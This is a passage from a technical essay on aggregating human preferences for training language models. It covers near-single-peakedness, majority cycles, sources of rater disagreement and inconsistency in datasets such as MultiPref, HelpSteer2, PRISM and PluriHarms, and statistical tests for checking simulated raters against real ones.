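One careless or unusual rater can break exact single-peakedness, so researchers also measure how far a profile is from it. They may count how many raters or how many responses they would have to remove, or how many swaps of neighbouring responses they would have to make, for every ranking to fit. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) studies how hard it is to recognise profiles that are close in this sense.

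Preferences that are nearly single-peaked can still produce a cycle. If three raters with the ranking C, A, B join the 100 in the running example, A beats B by 54 to 49, B beats C by 100 to 3, and C beats A by 52 to 51. Each exception to single-peakedness changes a margin by at most one vote, so the median favourite remains the Condorcet winner if each of its margins among the other raters exceeds the number of exceptions. In the running example, A's margin is only two votes, too small to meet this condition with three exceptions.

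The choice of measure matters too. Removing three raters makes this profile single-peaked, whereas the cycle of three equal groups requires removing a third of the raters. Counting how many responses must be removed would not distinguish the two cases, since removing any one of the three is enough in both.

### When a second dimension brings cycles back

Now suppose that raters also care about caution, meaning how many warnings and qualifications an answer includes. Score length and caution from 0 to 10, and let A be at (2, 2), B at (8, 3) and C at (5, 8). Each of three raters prefers responses closer to their own ideal:

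| Rater's ideal (length, caution) | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1.0 | 5.1 | 6.3 | A, B, C |
| (8, 4) | 6.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | B, C, A |
| (4, 7) | 5.4 | 5.7 | 1.4 | C, A, B |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the raters cared only about length, C would be the Condorcet winner, and if they cared only about caution, B would be.

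Adding a new response at the median of each dimension, (4, 4), does not solve this. It beats A, B and C by two votes to one, but loses to a response at (4.5, 2.6), which is closer to the first two raters' ideals. Any response can lose in this way. If a response is off the line through two raters' ideals, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both. No response can lie on all three such lines unless the three ideals are themselves in a line. Since a language model can always generate another response, this example has no stable majority winner.

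A two-dimensional version of single-peakedness barely restricts raters' rankings. The usual definition restricts them only when a response lies between two others on both axes. Elkind and colleagues prove that, with well-chosen axes, any set of rankings of up to four responses fits two dimensions, and any set of rankings of up to 16 fits three. They suggest that this may partly explain a 2013 result by Xin Sui and others, who found pairs of axes that fitted 47 to 65% of the voters in real elections.

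However, responses can vary in two ways without causing cycles if raters differ in only one. Suppose that everyone wants as much detail and as much caution as possible, and a rater's utility is

$$(1-t)\cdot\text{detail}+t\cdot\text{caution}$$

with only the weight $t$ differing between raters. If we line raters up by $t$, their preference between any two responses changes at most once along the line. Elkind and colleagues call such rankings single-crossing. With an odd number of raters, the median rater's entire ranking is then the majority ranking. Single-peakedness alone does not guarantee this. Three raters with the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CBAD, for example, produce the majority ranking BCAD, which none of them holds.

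### Evidence from raters

A brief search found no study that tests whether people's rankings of model responses are single-peaked. The nearest result is in *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), which treats metrics such as accuracy, response time and output length as voters that rank language models. On a test covering 57 subjects, 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics (41%) had single-peaked rankings on every subject. This result may not apply to human raters, because each combination had only three to six metrics, and trade-offs between accuracy and speed have no clear parallel in how people disagree about an answer.

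The Habermas Machine data described earlier would allow a direct test. If every ranking were equally likely (impartial culture), 4.7% of the five-person groups would be single-peaked by chance. A much higher rate would be evidence of structure in the rankings, but not necessarily of a shared axis, because general agreement on one ranking also raises the rate.

A specific axis such as length is easier to test, because a single rater's ranking can contradict it. If each rater ranks three responses of different lengths, random rankings would put the medium-length one last a third of the time. Raters who care mainly about length should rank it last much less often.

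## What disagreement among real raters looks like

Impartial culture, the Mallows model and single-peaked preferences are assumptions about raters, and the best aggregation rule depends on which one holds. To choose between these assumptions, we need to know how often and why real raters disagree, and whether they would give the same answers if asked again.

### How often raters split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined raters' individual answers in two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters compared each pair and could call one response slightly or clearly better, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a strong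 one.

A pair counts as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Raters agreed far less in MultiPref (weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268) and HelpSteer2 (0.389) than in the filtered HelpSteer3 data (0.89). HelpSteer2's original release also left out the samples raters disagreed on most, but Zhang and colleagues put them back.

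The rates of 39% and 24% are not directly comparable, because a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. They also don't show how evenly raters split. Two very different populations would produce almost the same rate with four raters (ignoring ties and strength of preference):

| Assumed population | Pairs on which four raters disagree | Share of those pairs that split 2–2 |
|---|---|---|
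| Every pair splits 88–12 | 40% | 17% |
| 45% of pairs split 50–50, and the rest are unanimous | 39% | 43% |

The first population could be people who agree but sometimes make mistakes. Raters in the second really disagree on some prompts and not on others. Four raters per pair are enough to tell the two populations apart by counting 2–2 splits, but three are too few because every disagreement among them is 2–1.

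### Why raters split

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and devised ten categories. Three of them then coded another 50 pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
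| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |

For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. When someone told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response described the server's strengths and the other imitated its command prompt.

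These shares are rough because the samples had only 50 to 100 pairs and the coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. At that sample size, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points, so the two verbosity figures may not really differ. The difference in refusals is too large to be chance and probably reflects the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests.

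Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than rater error, but their coding alone can't establish this. The coders looked for features that reasonable people might disagree about, but did not ask the raters for their reasons. They coded only pairs that raters disagreed on, so we don't know whether differences in response length are less common where raters agree. The error category covers mistakes in the responses, so there is no category for a rater who clicked the wrong button.

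Length is a natural candidate for the shared axis in the previous section, because verbosity is at the top of the table. But raters who see only a short response and a long one can't show that they prefer a medium length.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. One model was trained on the raters' combined scores to predict HelpSteer2 scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a preference and 0.86 points when most called a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the average difference was 1.34 points, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for ties.

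They also tested whether a small gap between scores predicts that raters disagree. They measured the chance that a random pair on which raters disagree has a smaller gap than a random pair on which they agree, so guessing would give 0.5. Bradley–Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large published reward models got 0.40 and 0.49.

Training on every label instead of the majority's choice did not help. In theory, training on all the labels should lead the model to give nearly equal scores to two responses that split raters evenly. That result assumes that developers know what share of raters prefers each response, whereas here the model had to infer the shares from the text of a new pair.

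Models that predicted a mean and a spread did somewhat better, at 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and were as accurate as Bradley–Terry at predicting raters' choices. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2 scores reached 0.65. These results are modest, but they show that disagreement depends partly on what the responses contain, because purely random slips would be equally likely on any pair.

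A language model acting as a judge did not flag divided pairs either. In MultiPref, it named a winner on 74% of the pairs that divided raters and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. When MultiPref raters were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

### Asking the same rater again

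None of this shows whether a rater would give the same answer on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence in two datasets in which some raters had judged identical or similar items.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 English-speaking participants, including samples matched to the British and American populations. It links each rating to a profile of the rater. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes the procedure. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated responses from up to four language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The conversation continued with the model they rated highest, and they rated two new responses at each later turn.

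The strictest test used cases in which the same rater had scored an identical response from the same model to an identical prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. They sorted these into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
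| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever the rater notices | 14 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, here one not yet settled | 1 | Use for training |

One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which Ghafouri and colleagues classed as a non-attitude. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This looked like a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

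The classification depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They assumed that nobody has real preferences about greetings, so they classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. The scores may also have depended on context. A rater might give the same greeting 100 beside weak responses and 10 beside better ones, or see it at a different point in a conversation. The 44 cases don't show how often raters are inconsistent, because the analysis left out repeated ratings that stayed within 15 points.

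Ghafouri and colleagues' overall rates include scores for similar items as well as identical ones. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of scores (20%) differed by at least 15 points, but only 65 of those 136 involved identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have given different scores because the responses differed, as the exercise intended.

In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the paper reports 43,933 pairs rather than 683, and an inconsistency rate of 55%. Many of these pairs are probably competing responses to the same prompt. The paper also reports an inconsistency rate of 56% for the typical PRISM rater, which fits the larger set much better than the smaller one.

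The other dataset was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which American raters judged how harmful prompts are. It contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar ones. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. On those pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

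The share of raters who gave widely different scores to the two prompts in a pair varied a lot across the three pairs. It was only 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests about pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. But the average rating also differed by 15 points between the two reactor prompts, so raters as a group may have seen a real difference that the researchers didn't.

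### Removing inconsistent raters

The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To identify those raters, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

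Each ratio is the variance of a rater's scores within a theme divided by the average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across prompts in general. The filter removes the half of raters with the higher average ratios.

This is a questionable measure of consistency, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Suppose half the prompts concern self-harm and half school records, and each theme has as many mild prompts as severe ones. One rater gives 90 to every self-harm prompt and 10 to every school records prompt. Another gives 90 to every severe prompt and 10 to every mild one. Both follow a clear rule and would give the same answers again, but the first has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1, so the filter would keep only the first, who ignores severity.

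The raters the filter removed also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the others did, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But lenient raters may draw finer distinctions within a theme, in which case the filter removes a point of view rather than noise.

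Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is some evidence that the filter doesn't single out a social group. It can still exclude people who share an opinion but few other traits. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to individual raters were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus, so at least some of the differences between its raters are stable.

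The headline figures may also overstate the effect. The 13-point gap is between the two halves of the panel, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To count reversed verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score exceeded 50. Groups of consistent raters reversed 17 of the verdicts reached by groups drawn from the whole panel, and groups of inconsistent raters reversed 11.

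If the headline figure of 18.6% covers only the 17 reversed verdicts, there were about 91 prompts. If it covers both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed only about 11% of verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

### How much disagreement is inconsistency?

Repeated questions allow a more direct test. Let $p_i$ be the chance that rater $i$ prefers A to B on any one occasion. Let $D_{\text{between}}$ be the chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree, and $D_{\text{within}}$ the chance that a random rater gives two different answers when asked twice. If the answers are independent, then

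$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where the variance is taken across raters. If everyone has the same $p_i$, people disagree with each other exactly as often as they disagree with themselves. If the raters in the running example never make mistakes, two of them disagree about A and B half the time, and none of them ever changes their answer.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding by Abercrombie and others that raters in four language-labelling tasks gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. If the same held for choices between two responses, each rater would depart from their usual answer about 15% of the time. Four raters who all usually preferred the same response would then disagree on 47% of pairs, more than the 39% in MultiPref.

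Inconsistency could therefore account for all the disagreement Zhang and colleagues found, without any lasting differences between raters, or for only a small part of it. Widely used datasets rarely include two judgments of the same response by the same rater, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, so it isn't possible to tell which.

Adding repeats would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is harder when each rater does little work. Fifteen repeats would be about 7% of the work for MultiPref's raters, who judged 225 examples each on average, and 20% for HelpSteer2's, who judged 75.

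### What each dataset can show

A preference profile needs several raters and a full ranking from each. The datasets usually have one or the other:

| Dataset | Raters | What each rater judges | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 189 | Which of two responses is better, and how clearly | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | Two responses, scored from 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Up to four responses at first, then two per turn | Usually 1 |
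| PluriHarms | About 100 | The harmfulness of a prompt, from 0 to 100 | Most of the panel |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | About eight responses | 10 |

(The PersonalLLM figures are from Fang and colleagues, who used its reward models as substitutes for human raters.)

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 give a rough estimate of the share of raters who prefer each response. Four raters can't measure a 51–49 split, and processing their answers can make the split look more decisive. For example, Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side and discard pairs that come out exactly even. If no rater reports a tie, four raters split 2–2 on 37% of pairs whose true split is 51–49. Once those are discarded, the average majority on the remaining pairs is 80%.

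Finding clusters of like-minded raters requires people who have judged the same items. If MultiPref assigned its pairs at random, two raters would share only three or four on average. In HelpSteer2, two raters would usually share none. Researchers would have to compare raters by some general tendency instead, such as how often they choose the longer response. PluriHarms is much better suited because most of the panel rated the same prompts, but its clusters would reflect views about harmful requests rather than about responses.

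**Rankings and cycles.** PRISM participants scored up to four responses to an opening prompt, and those scores can be used to rank the responses. But participants wrote their own prompts, so each set of responses usually has only one rater's ranking, and a single rater's scores cannot form a cycle. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several raters for each pair, but a cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt. PersonalLLM has enough responses and enough scores for each, but the scores come from reward models, so any cycles would not reflect disagreement among people.

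A search found no published counts of majority cycles among human raters of model responses, though some may exist. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* says cycles occur in real data, but the evidence it cites is a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard, which long predates RLHF.

If enough PRISM participants rated the same language models, researchers might be able to count majority cycles among the models. The ratings would cover responses to many different prompts, so a cycle among models wouldn't show that preferences over the responses to any one prompt are cyclic.

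The Habermas Machine rankings come closest to the data needed. Researchers could calculate the share of five-person groups with no Condorcet winner and compare it with the 14% expected under impartial culture. But those groups ranked statements on discussion topics, so the result might not carry over to the ordinary requests in MultiPref, where raters disagreed most often about length.

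## Statistical tests of simulated preferences against real ones

Researchers often fill gaps in human data with simulated raters, which are statistical models or prompted language models that stand in for people. Statistical tests can show whether simulated answers resemble real ones, but only in ways that the data capture, and data with one comparison per rater leave out a lot.

### What single comparisons leave out

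The first section mentioned two populations that split evenly on every pair. In population X, half the raters rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A. In population Y, all six rankings are equally common. X is single-peaked, with B in the middle, and Y is impartial culture. If each rater makes only one comparison, the answers from both populations are distributed like fair coin tosses, so adding raters would not help to tell the populations apart.

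Two comparisons from each rater can distinguish X from Y if the pairs share a response. In X, every rater who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in Y only a third of such raters do, because ABC is the only one of their three possible rankings (ABC, ACB and CAB) that puts B above C. There is therefore a 96% chance that at least one of three raters from Y will give a combination of answers that is impossible in X. Mistakes make the populations harder to distinguish. If raters depart from their usual answer 15% of the time, the rate worked out in the previous section, it takes about 25 raters to identify the right population 95% of the time.

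For three responses, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole rater distribution, provided that raters make no mistakes and the survey covers every combination of two pairs. The share of raters with the ranking ABC is simply the share who prefer both A to B and B to C, and the same works for the other five rankings. With four responses it no longer works. There are 24 rankings, so a distribution has 23 free shares, but two comparisons per rater measure at most 21 quantities: six pairwise shares, and 15 rates at which answers on two different pairs go together. Some different populations must therefore look the same. (Ge and colleagues' result that two comparisons are enough depended on their linear model of preferences.)

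Anyone collecting data to test simulated raters should therefore have each rater judge several pairs of responses to the same prompt, or rank all the responses, and should keep rater identifiers. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only two responses per prompt, so they cannot be used to distinguish populations like X and Y.

### Testing whether one set of scores fits

The null hypothesis of a lack-of-fit test is that a single set of scores produced all the comparisons. The usual statistic divides the squared gap between each observed share and its fitted probability by the share's expected sampling variance, then adds up the results. In the running example, each Bradley–Terry probability is 18 points away from the observed share. If 100 raters compare each pair, with a different rater for every comparison, the total is 52. If the model were right, the total would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.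 With ten comparisons per pair and the same shares, it would be about 5, just above that threshold.

Passing such a test reveals little about the raters. Populations X and Y both fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with equal scores for all three responses, although one is polarised and the other has no structure.

Failing the test doesn't prove there is a majority cycle either, since the running example fails it but has no cycle. Statisticians therefore also test weaker conditions. In the table below, $p_{ij}$ is the share of raters who prefer $i$ to $j$, and each condition applies whenever $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half.

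| Condition | What it requires | Running example | Three equal groups in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | Log-odds of $i$ over $k$ equal the sum of the other two log-odds | Fails | Fails |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | $p_{ik}$ is at least the larger of $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ | Fails | Fails |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | $p_{ik}$ is at least the smaller of the two | Holds | Fails |
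| Weak stochastic transitivity | $p_{ik}$ is at least one half | Holds | Fails |

If the data fail the Bradley–Terry test, the logistic curve may just have the wrong shape. Failing strong stochastic transitivity is more serious, because it rules out every model in which raters compare scores plus independent noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong stochastic transitivity on the choices of language models. The test fits a curve from gaps in Borda score to win probabilities without assuming the curve's shape. It rejected strong stochastic transitivity for nearly every combination of model and dataset.

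Only a failure of weak stochastic transitivity implies a majority cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) presents a test of that condition. Confirming a cycle takes a lot of data when the majorities are narrow. In the mixture of three Mallows groups described earlier, each majority in the cycle is 52.4%. Researchers would need about 4,300 independent comparisons of each pair to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that all three majorities exceed one half.

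### How small a misfit a test can detect

The power of a test is its chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, studied a test's lowest power across all departures of a given size from the Bradley–Terry model. They measured size as the typical gap between the true shares and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model.

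Their method first estimates a positive score $\pi_i$ for each response. Under Bradley–Terry, $p_{ij}=\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, so the following sum is zero when the model holds and positive when it does not:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\big[(\pi_i+\pi_j)\,p_{ij}-\pi_i\big]^2$$

The test statistic estimates this sum and corrects for sampling noise. The correction requires at least two comparisons of each pair. With $n$ responses and $k$ comparisons of every pair, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this rate when every pair is compared. Evidence accumulates across pairs, so with two comparisons per pair, quadrupling the number of responses halves the detectable gap. The guarantee assumes that all shares stay between fixed limits above 0 and below 1. The unanimous preference for B over C in the running example violates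 this assumption.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests for graded comparisons, in which each answer also records how much better one item is. Let $\bar Y_{ij}$ be the average margin by which $i$ beats $j$ over $n_{ij}$ comparisons, and let $\hat\mu_i$ be the fitted score of $i$. The null hypothesis is that the true margins are differences of scores, and the statistic is

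$$R=\sum_{i<j}n_{ij}\big[\bar Y_{ij}-(\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j)\big]^2$$

If the null hypothesis holds and the errors are normal, $R$ is distributed as a weighted sum of squared normal variables, so researchers can simulate it to find the rejection threshold. The test checks for triples whose margins don't sum to zero around the cycle, such as A beating B by 1, B beating C by 1 and C beating A by 1.

In a simulation with 30 items, two cyclic triples and ten comparisons of each pair, Singh and Davidov's test detected the misfit 82% of the time. The standard test, which Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940, counts majority cycles and detected the misfit only 8% of the time. Neither test can work if the compared pairs contain no loop, because some set of scores then fits the average margins exactly. With one comparison per pair, Singh and Davidov's test also needs outside information, either the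 size of the noise or a list of the items likely to be in cycles.

Graded answers can hide conflict between raters. Suppose the three equal groups in a cycle each value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, and report the differences. The average margin of A over B is then $(1-2+1)/3=0$, as are the other two averages. The test detects no inconsistency, although majorities of two thirds form a cycle. The same happens whenever each rater's margins are differences on that rater's own scale, because averaging them gives differences between average utilities. A rejection on graded data such as HelpSteer3's would therefore more likely come from individual raters whose margins for A over B and B over C do not sum to their margin for A over C, perhaps because the scale stops at 3. Detecting majority cycles requires the win-or-lose version of the data. Singh and Davidov outline a Bradley–Terry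 version of their test but leave a more powerful one to future work.

They also applied the graded test to nine seasons of American professional basketball, and it rejected the null hypothesis in every season. But the teams involved in cycles kept changing. A team that was part of a cycle in one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, against 39% for other teams. A dataset can contain real misfit even when most of its cycles don't last, so researchers who find a cycle among responses should check it with new raters. Misfit can also have a cause unrelated to preferences. Makur and Singh mention home advantage in sport, and the equivalent for raters would be a tendency to pick whichever response appears first.

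Two other approaches give more detail than a pass-or-fail test of fit. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) splits the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part, then calculates the probability that each of the three transitivity conditions holds. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) fits a model that allows cycles and compares its predictions with those of Bradley–Terry. In its best model of matches in the video game StarCraft II, over 70% of triples of players violated transitivity. Players choose between strategies, so they may produce cycles much more often than raters do.

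### Comparing real and simulated answers directly

A two-sample test needs no model of either group. Its null hypothesis is that real and simulated raters have the same pairwise shares. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, give a test of this kind. Suppose that $k$ real and $k$ simulated raters compare each pair, and that the first response wins $X$ times among the real raters and $Y$ times among the simulated ones. The statistic is then

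$$T=\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left[\frac{X(X-1)+Y(Y-1)}{2(k-1)}-\frac{XY}{k}\right]$$

The expected contribution of a pair is $\tfrac{k}{2}(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two true shares. It is zero when the shares are equal, so sampling noise does not raise $T$ on average.

A permutation procedure determines whether $T$ is large enough to reject the null hypothesis:

1. Calculate $T$ from the data.
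2. For each pair, pool the real and simulated answers and divide them again at random, keeping the two groups the same size. Calculate $T$ again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the fraction of reshuffled datasets with a $T$ at least as large as the original.

The formula requires at least two answers per pair from each group, and Rastogi and colleagues prove that no test can work with only one without further assumptions. Suppose all members of a simulated population give the same answer on any one pair, but the favoured response varies arbitrarily from pair to pair. With only one answer per pair, this population can't be distinguished from people who split evenly on each pair.

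With $d$ responses and all pairs compared $k$ times, the test reliably detects a typical difference in shares of $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon^2$ is at least some unspecified constant divided by $kd$. By a rough calculation, if raters split nearly evenly and each pair has four real and four simulated raters, the test needs about 2,400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a typical difference of 10 percentage points. With MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs, the smallest typical difference it could detect with the same probability would be about 7 points.

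A test aimed at a particular difference needs far less data. If simulated raters choose the longer response 60% of the time and real raters 50%, comparing those rates on about 100 pairs would reveal the difference. But the test would miss any difference unrelated to length.

Rastogi and colleagues used the general test to compare two ways of asking people for judgments. In six tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 100 workers per task either compared items in pairs or rated each item, and the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons. The two sets of answers differed (p = 0.003). Most of the tasks had a correct answer, such as the age of a person in a photograph or the distance between two cities, though workers also judged matters of taste, such as the quality of an advertising tagline. The test shuffled comparisons individually, but each worker supplied about six on average, so the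 p-value is reliable only if each worker's answers were close to independent of one another. Still, the result is a good reason to ask simulated raters the same kind of question as real ones. If HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately and the simulated raters compared responses in pairs, the format alone might produce a difference.

### Comparing whole rankings

When raters rank whole lists, Rastogi and colleagues break the rankings into pairs and calculate the same statistic, but they reshuffle complete rankings rather than individual comparisons, because comparisons taken from one ranking depend on each other. With this test, they found that preferences differed by age, sex and region in a survey of 5,000 people who each ranked ten kinds of sushi.

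However, the statistic still uses only pairwise shares, so it cannot separate X from Y, even if its error rate is low when the populations are identical.

The average disagreement between raters can't separate X from Y either, because in both populations two random raters order 1.5 of the three pairs differently on average. But the disagreement is distributed differently. In X two raters disagree about all the pairs or none, while in Y they disagree about one or two of them two thirds of the time.

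A better measure gives two rankings a similarity of $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of pairs they order differently and $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. With $\phi=0.5$, the average similarity is 0.56 for two raters from X, and 0.44 for two raters from Y or one from each population. A permutation test that compares the similarity within each group to the similarity between groups can therefore separate X from Y. Rastogi and colleagues included two tests by Mania and others (2018) in their sushi experiment, and one of them is based on this idea.

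### Checking features that the fit did not use

A predictive check can show how a simulation is wrong, which a two-sample test may not. Researchers fit a model of raters to the data, then use it to generate many new datasets with the same number of raters and the same comparisons. They choose a feature of the data that matters to them as the test statistic and see whether its value in the real data would be unusual among the generated datasets. The null hypothesis is that the fitted model produced the real data.

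The feature should be one that the fit did not already match. For example, take the Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the running example and use them to simulate Luce raters, who differ only by chance:

| Feature | 100 real raters | 100 simulated raters, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Borda winner | B | B |
| Copeland winner | A | B |
| Raters who prefer B to C | 100 | 82 |
| Raters who rank C first | 0 | 13 |
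| Chance that two raters give the same ranking | 50% | 26% |

The simulation reproduces the correct Borda winner, but this isn't evidence for it, because the fit matches each response's total share by design. The other rows show that the model is wrong. Only about one in a million simulated panels would contain nobody who ranks C first.

Researchers can test agreement within raters by comparing how often real and simulated raters give the same answer when a question is repeated, and how often their answers on linked pairs agree. If real raters sometimes contradict themselves, simulated raters who never do are a poor match. A simulation that draws a new rater for every answer will probably show too little agreement within raters.

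**Cluster sizes.** A clustering algorithm set to find two groups will find them in almost any data. In Y, it might separate raters who prefer A to C from those who prefer C to A, which gives two equal groups, just as in X. But members of the same group in X have identical rankings, while two random members of the same group in Y disagree on an average of 0.9 pairs out of three. Researchers should therefore run the same algorithm on real and simulated data and compare both the group sizes and the agreement within groups.

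*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the cycles among triples of films in language models' choices, and compares the count with two simulations of the same comparisons, one using coin tosses and the other a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Cycle counts can be a weak way to tell populations apart. Three raters from X never produce a cycle, and three from Y produce one only 5.6% of the time, so it would take 53 panels of three, or 159 raters, to have a 95% chance of seeing a cycle in Y. Three raters are enough to tell X from Y if each makes two linked comparisons.

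Researchers apply Borda, Copeland and the other rules to the real panel and to many simulated panels, then compare the winners and the margins. Of the tests, this one is the most directly relevant to choosing a rule. The margins matter because a simulation can get the winner right while making a close contest look decisive.

### Held-out raters and prompts

A flexible model can reproduce its training data and still predict badly, so testing it on new data is a stricter check. The choice of which data to hold back depends on what the simulation is for. Researchers can test predictions about raters in the training data by holding back some of each rater's answers. To test predictions about new raters, they need to hold back all the answers from some raters. If the simulated raters will be used on new questions, researchers also have to hold back whole prompts and any close paraphrases.

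Predictions should cover combinations of answers as well as the overall share of raters who give each answer. Suppose the held-out raters come from population X, and a model must predict each rater's choice between B and C from their choice between A and B. A model of X gives the correct answer a probability of 1, a model of population Y gives it 1/3, and a model that ignores the first choice gives it 1/2. The model of Y therefore does worse than the model that ignores the first choice. All three would do equally well if they predicted only the overall shares.

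Researchers can also split the real raters into two halves at random, then compare the halves' preferences with each other and with those of the simulated raters. A good simulation should be about as close to each half as the halves are to each other, provided that it has as many raters as one half and they answer the same questions.

### Dependent answers and repeated tests

MultiPref contains about 42,500 answers, an average of 225 from each rater. These provide much less information than 42,500 answers from different people. If two answers from the same rater have a correlation of only 0.05 on some measure, such as whether the rater picks the longer response, the variance of the overall rate is $1+224\times0.05=12.2$ times what independent answers would give. The rate is then only as precise as an estimate from about 3,500 independent answers.

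Tests that ignore this will report differences that do not exist. The remedy, which follows from Rastogi and colleagues' treatment of rankings, is to reshuffle whatever the researchers sampled independently. If each rater answered many questions, a permutation test should move all of a rater's answers together, and the simulated raters should receive the same sets of questions as the real ones. Answers to the same prompt can also be related, so confidence intervals should allow for the choice of both prompts and raters.

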